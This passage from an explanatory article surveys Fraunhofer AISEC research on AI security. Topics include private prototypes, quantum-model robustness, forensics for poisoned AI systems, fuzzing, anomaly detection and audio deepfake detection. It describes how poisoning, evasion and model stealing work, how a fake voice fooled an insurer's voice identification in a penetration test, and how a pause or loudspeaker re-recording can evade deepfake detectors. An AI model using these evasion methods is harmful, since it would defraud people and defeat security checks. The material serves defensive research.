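A model can also leak its training data. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning*, a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Dariush Wahdany works at AISEC and did part of the research as a visitor at CISPA. Franziska Boenisch was a co-author.

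The paper relies on differential privacy, as Boenisch's earlier work with Mühl did. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. In its strict form, if two training runs use data that differ by one record, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely in one run as in the other. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The standard method adds random noise at every training step, which reduces accuracy most when ε is small, data is scarce, or some classes are much rarer than others.

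Wahdany and colleagues avoid most of this training. They use an encoder, a network already trained on public images, to turn each private image into a list of numbers. They average these lists within each class, add noise once, and publish the result as the class's prototype. A new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. In a second version, they privately choose a public image to represent each class, so they publish no average of private images.

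They tested the method with four encoders and four image datasets, and reported strong accuracy at high privacy and state-of-the-art results on imbalanced data. Rare classes are still at a disadvantage, at least in the first version, because the noise added to a class's prototype is inversely proportional to the size of the class. A class with 10 images gets 100 times as much noise as one with 1,000. The method also depends on a public encoder that suits the private images.

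### Are quantum models safer?

Some researchers hope that quantum machine learning models will resist adversarial examples better than ordinary models. *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022) reported that quantum classifiers showed "notably enhanced robustness" against classical attacks. In related experiments, attacks designed for ordinary networks failed on quantum models, while attacks designed for quantum models worked on ordinary ones.

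Wendlinger and colleagues, who belong to Debus's quantum group, tested this idea in a 2024 paper that CST lists among its publications. They made small images of four simple shapes, including a minus and a plus sign, to see whether an attack altered the shape meaningfully (for instance, by adding a vertical bar to a minus) or just added noise. They then trained two quantum models and two ordinary ones, an image network and a "Fourier network" that closely imitates the mathematics of one of the quantum models.

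Attacks transferred in both directions between quantum and ordinary models. The quantum models became more robust when the researchers added regularization, which penalizes a model for reacting too strongly to its inputs. This counts against the idea that quantum models are robust by design. But the test was small, with 1,000 training images of 16 by 16 pixels and a main quantum model of 8 qubits, so it doesn't show what larger quantum computers will do.

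However, Dowling, West and Southwell (2024) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* that quantum classifiers are protected in certain scenarios, for example against weak changes to data of the kind they trained on. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the proof doesn't cover every model and attack. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) still treats the advantage as a "central hypothesis". The project for the Federal Office for Information Security mentioned earlier, in which the company AQT is also a partner, therefore addresses an open question.

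### From research to public authorities and courts

The department is also a partner in MÖVE, a project led by Bundesdruckerei GmbH, the federal government's security printing company. The project compares how well AI models meet the needs of the public sector, to help authorities choose which to use. Fraunhofer AISEC calls it the first holistic comparison of this kind. The institute has also joined the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an international initiative under the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's members develop shared tools and good practice for building and running AI securely.

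The newest project aims to develop ways of proving in court that someone has manipulated an AI system that analyses images or video. It is part of "Forensics of Intelligent Systems", a research programme for which Germany's agency for innovation in cybersecurity signed the contract on 9 December 2025, according to Cyberagentur's *FIS research program* (2025). AISEC is in one of the programme's three teams, with the IT company Atos, a second Fraunhofer institute, the University of Cologne and an internet security institute in Gelsenkirchen.

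CST appears to be the AISEC department responsible for the project on forensic analysis of AI systems. Fraunhofer AISEC's announcement, *Research Project Provides Court-Proof Methods for Forensic Analysis of AI Systems*, does not name the department, but it quotes Sperl on the project as head of CST. It also shows that he still held that post at the end of 2025.

The project concentrates on systems that keep learning while in use, which are especially hard to investigate. By the time someone notices that a camera system has started to overlook certain people, the model may have changed many times and the poisoned images may be gone. The partners therefore aim for "forensic readiness", which means deciding in advance what to record and how to store it so that a court will accept it as evidence. They plan a laboratory where they will attack existing models and check which traces remain. AISEC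 takes the defender's side in these simulations. The attacks include evasion, poisoning and model stealing, in which someone copies a model, often to prepare an attack on the original.

This is a higher standard than the earlier defences had to meet. iTrim can discard some genuine data along with the poisoned data, as long as the final model predicts well. An investigator, however, has to show that a particular record was planted and that the damage did not come from an ordinary mistake in the data.

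## AI as a tool for security, from bug finding to deepfake detection

CST's other direction, using AI for security work, began with fuzzing, which tests a program by giving it altered files. Many random alterations are wasted because the program detects the damage early and stops reading the file. A good fuzzer therefore needs a way to choose alterations that reach deeper into the program.

### Bug finding as a game

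Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, compared this choice to picking a move in chess or Go. Patrice Godefroid and Rishabh Singh worked at Microsoft Research. The three used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns good moves by trying many and seeing what they earn. Their game has three parts:

- The state is a short stretch of the input file, 32 bytes long in most of the tests.
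- An action is a change to that stretch, such as flipping random bits, shuffling bytes, deleting the stretch or inserting a word from a dictionary.
- The reward comes from running the program on the changed file. It can be the number of different blocks of code that the program executes, the time it takes, or both.

A neural network estimates how much total reward each action will bring. The fuzzer usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another to keep exploring. After each run, it corrects the estimate. Suppose the estimate for deleting a stretch of the file was 10, but the run brought a reward of 12 and the best next action is estimated to bring another 5. If future rewards count for 90 percent of immediate ones, the better estimate is 12 + 0.9 × 5 = 16.5, and training moves the network's output part of the way from 10 towards 16.5. In practice, the prototype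 restored the original file after every change, so it learned which single changes bring high rewards and did not plan long sequences.

The researchers tested it on pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files, starting from one 168-kilobyte file. After 1,000 rounds, the learned choices produced 7.75 percent more reward than random ones for code coverage and 7 percent more for running time. Combining the two gave a gain of 11.3 percent. A network trained on the first half of the file still gave a 4.7 percent gain on the second half, so a user could switch off the slow training after a while.

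These are modest gains on one program, and the paper has no count of bugs found. The coverage reward also included blocks of code that earlier inputs had already reached. When the researchers rewarded only new blocks, which is closer to what a bug hunter wants, the method no longer beat random changes. They rightly called their evidence preliminary.

Learning-based fuzzing has since become its own field. *AdaRare* (2026) cites the 2018 paper alongside later fuzzers, including one that applies reinforcement learning to operating system kernels and several that adapt their strategy while running. Language models are now another way to find bugs, and Fraunhofer AISEC warns that they help attackers identify vulnerabilities quickly.

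### Anomaly detection and false alarms

Fuzzing finds flaws before an attacker does, while anomaly detection is meant to catch the attack itself. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020), in *A³*, short for Activation Anomaly Analysis, reused the idea behind DLA, that a network's internal activity looks different when its input is unusual. Their design combines three networks:

1. The target network learns some other task from normal data. In most of the tests it is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it.
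2. The anomaly network produces artificial anomalies, because real ones are scarce. In the main tests it simply generates random noise.
3. The alarm network reads the target network's activations and learns to separate normal data from the artificial anomalies and a few real ones.

The team tested A³ on handwritten characters, network traffic and card payments, with at most 100 real anomalies for training. It had the best or joint best average precision in 11 of 17 experiments against up to four other methods. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over settings from strict to lenient. On the larger network dataset, it fell only from 0.89 when the attack types were all known to 0.87 when the test included a new one. On the other network dataset, isolation forest, a simple method from 2008, did better than A³ in three of the four experiments. When A³ was trained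 without any real anomalies, its results ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, depending on which handwritten digits counted as normal.

On the card payments, A³ gave a random fraudulent payment a higher score than a random normal one 96 percent of the time, but its average precision was only 0.78. The first figure can mislead on its own. Only 492 of the about 285,000 payments in the dataset are fraudulent, so misjudging even a tiny share of the normal ones produces many false alarms.

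Attacks on a company network can be rarer still. Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the normal events. That makes 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 9 percent of the alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 92 hours of work a day. Catching every attack would barely raise the share of real alarms. To make half of them real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent of normal events, a tenth of the original rate.

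### Silence as a giveaway

The department's largest body of work on AI as a tool for security concerns audio deepfakes. In a penetration test described on Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes* page, the institute's team got into a customer's account at a major German insurance company by fooling its voice identification. Ten minutes of a public speech by the customer were enough to make the fake.

Researchers usually measure detectors by their equal error rate. A detector gives each recording a score, and recordings that score above a chosen threshold count as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50 percent.

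For years, most detectors learned from data published by ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting fake speech. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that genuine recordings in the 2019 data tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than fake ones. Speech generators usually don't produce these pauses. The team trained a small network only on the length of the opening silence, and it reached an equal error rate of 15.1 percent.

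They then cut the silences to see how much other detectors depended on them.

| Detector | Equal error rate with silence | With silence cut |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Silence is thus a shortcut, an accidental cue that a model uses instead of the property it was meant to learn. The table makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because cutting the silence also removes legitimate evidence. The researchers pointed out that a real pause contains faint background noise that a speech generator may not imitate well. But the small network did much better than chance without access to this noise. An attacker could exploit the shortcut by adding a pause to the fake.

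The group went on to publish methods for detecting and removing shortcuts in other kinds of data.

### From the laboratory to the internet

A benchmark with a shortcut makes detectors look better than they are. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) measured how much worse detectors perform outside the benchmark. They rebuilt twelve detectors, trained them on the 2019 ASVspoof data, and tested them on In-the-Wild, a collection they assembled of 37.9 hours of real and fake audio of 58 politicians and celebrities. The 17.2 hours of fakes came from clips openly presented as fake, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. The team matched them with genuine speeches and podcasts by the same people.

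The best detector in the laboratory test had an equal error rate of 1.2 percent there and about 37 percent on the new recordings. RawNet2 did best on the new recordings, at 33.9 percent. Many detectors had rates above 50 percent, meaning they tended to rate genuine speech as more suspicious than fakes. Adding the rest of the ASVspoof data to RawNet2's training lowered its rate only to 33.1 percent. The researchers concluded that the field may have tailored its detectors too closely to one benchmark.

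One remedy is more varied training data. To build *MLAAD*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) took texts from a collection of genuine recordings in eight languages, translated them where necessary, and converted them to speech with many generators. The first version, from January 2024, contained 63 hours of fake speech from 21 generators. Version 11, from September 2026, has 1,153.6 hours in 54 languages from 205 generators. About a quarter of the speech is in English.

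The paper tests only the first version. It reports accuracy rather than the equal error rate, because the equal error rate can't be calculated for a test set made up entirely of fakes and assumes an ideal setting that users don't know in practice. MLAAD and the 2019 ASVspoof data each produced the best detector on four of eight test sets, and the researchers called the two datasets complementary.

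ASVspoof did better than this even split suggests. Two of MLAAD's wins were on tests that left out detectors trained on the 2019 data. The other two were on sets containing only fakes, where a detector that calls everything fake scores 100 percent. ASVspoof won on all three sets that had both genuine and fake speech and allowed a direct comparison, for example by 79.7 to 68.0 percent on In-the-Wild. The current version of MLAAD is much larger and may well do better, as the researchers expect.

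MLAAD has been more clearly successful as a test collection for other researchers. *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, trains detectors on German, English and Spanish, then tests them on five other languages, including Polish and Ukrainian.

### People against machines

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) compared how well people and machines detect fake speech. In an online game, 472 people played 14,912 rounds in which they and a detector judged the same clips from the 2019 ASVspoof data. A detector that could use the silence shortcut was right 95 percent of the time, and people 80 percent. Once the researchers removed the silences, people and machine performed about equally well and did poorly on many of the same fakes. On clips from two advanced speech generators, both were right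 only 50 to 60 percent of the time. Players improved over roughly the first ten rounds and then levelled off. IT experience made no difference to their accuracy.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the game with 1,768 people and 138 speech generators. People recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 percent reported for 2021. But they recognised only 64.1 percent of the genuine clips, down from 72.7 percent. The researchers see the drop as growing distrust of real recordings, which could weaken audio evidence in journalism and in court even when nobody has faked anything.

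This is plausible, but the genuine clips had changed too. In 2021 they came from studio recordings. The newer set included speeches and podcasts of uneven quality from In-the-Wild, and some of those may sound more artificial. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would help separate the two explanations.

The detector in the 2026 study was right 94.5 percent of the time overall, much more often than people, but its accuracy fell to about 84 percent on two newer families of speech generator. It may have been trained on speech from some of the generators in the test, since its training included public data and most of the fakes came from public collections.

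Müller and Choong describe the machine's lead over people as stable because they put its 2021 accuracy at 95.5 percent. That is close to the earlier paper's result for the detector with the silence shortcut. The fairer 2021 detector was roughly level with people, so by that comparison the machine's lead is mostly new.

### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

Attackers can exploit another weakness in detectors without technical skill, by playing the fake through a loudspeaker and recording it with a microphone. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded speech this way with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, in six languages and with four speech generators. They produced 132.5 hours of audio, half of it genuine.

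Re-recording the audio raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7 to 18.2 percent. Nearly all the additional errors were fakes that the detector missed. It still accepted about 98 percent of the genuine recordings, but its accuracy on fakes from one popular generator fell from 100 to 59.4 percent. Adding ordinary noise to the fakes had little effect, so re-recording probably removes or masks the subtle traces the detector relies on.

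The team then retrained the detector on audio altered to sound as if someone had played it in a room. This lowered the equal error rate on re-recorded audio to about 11 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because the acoustic profiles used for training came from the same rooms and equipment as the test, and a real defender would not know which loudspeaker the attacker used.

### How far "reliably" holds

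Fraunhofer AISEC writes on the department's web page that AI offers a way to "reliably expose deepfakes", but the department's studies support a weaker claim. Detectors work well on clean recordings from familiar speech generators, and much less well on new generators or re-recorded sound. The institute is more careful in a blog post, *How to build suitable datasets for successful detection of audio deepfakes*, where it writes that a detector's effectiveness depends largely on its data. "Unmasking real-world audio deepfakes", a 2025 paper that Müller co-wrote with David Combei, Adriana Stan and others, likewise takes what its subtitle calls a data-centric approach.

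Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since the 2022 study. In a benchmark by the company Podonos, reported in Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark*, Resemble AI's detector was 98.05 percent accurate, missing 1.4 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 2.5 percent of the genuine recordings. But another commercial product flagged more than half of the genuine recordings as fake, and four open-source detectors were right less than two-thirds of the time. By October 2026 the benchmark covered 28 systems, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one vendor's product.

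Resemble AI sells both synthetic voices and deepfake detection, and Müller has advised it part-time since 2024. He lists the company as an affiliation on the MLAAD, replay and 2026 listening papers. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it does not discredit the results, several of which reflect poorly on detectors.

Whether 98 percent is reliable enough depends on the use. If a journalist checks suspicious clips, half of them fake, about 97 percent of the clips that Resemble AI's detector flags would be fake, assuming it does as well as in the benchmark. If a bank screens 10,000 calls, ten of them fake, the same detector would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 250 genuine customers, so only 4 percent of the flagged calls would be fake. The bank could still ask flagged callers for a second identity check, but it could not hang up on all of them.

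A good detection score is also not permanent, because speech generators keep changing. Fraunhofer IDMT, a sister institute for digital media technology, wrote in 2026 that existing detection methods are increasingly reaching their limits. It was announcing a new detection project, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but the weaker results on newer generators also support its claim.

### AIgenCY

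AIgenCY, the €5 million project on generative AI, deals with fraud and several other threats. Freie Universität Berlin announced its part in the project, which runs until 2027, in March 2024. It contributes through the research group of Gerhard Wunder, one of CST's two heads. According to the university's *AIgenCY* page, the partners include Konrad Rieck at the Technical University of Berlin and Mario Fritz and Thorsten Holz at CISPA. CISPA's *Examining cybersecurity in the era of generative AI* names critical infrastructure as a particular concern.

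Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI in cyberspace*, a chapter of the 2024 annual report, lists five themes:

- malware written by AI, and countermeasures
- social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker), disinformation and fraud
- how attackers gather and process information before an attack
- explaining how generative models reach their outputs, and finding their systematic weaknesses
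- watermarks that show where data came from, and anomaly detection

The partners also plan an experimental laboratory where they can try out attacks and defences under realistic conditions.

The chapter describes plans and reports no findings. In June 2025, a working group of Germany's National Cyber Security Council published a discussion paper on generative AI and cybersecurity, with Eckert as lead author. The paper covers similar topics, but it is an overview by an advisory body and not a result of the project.
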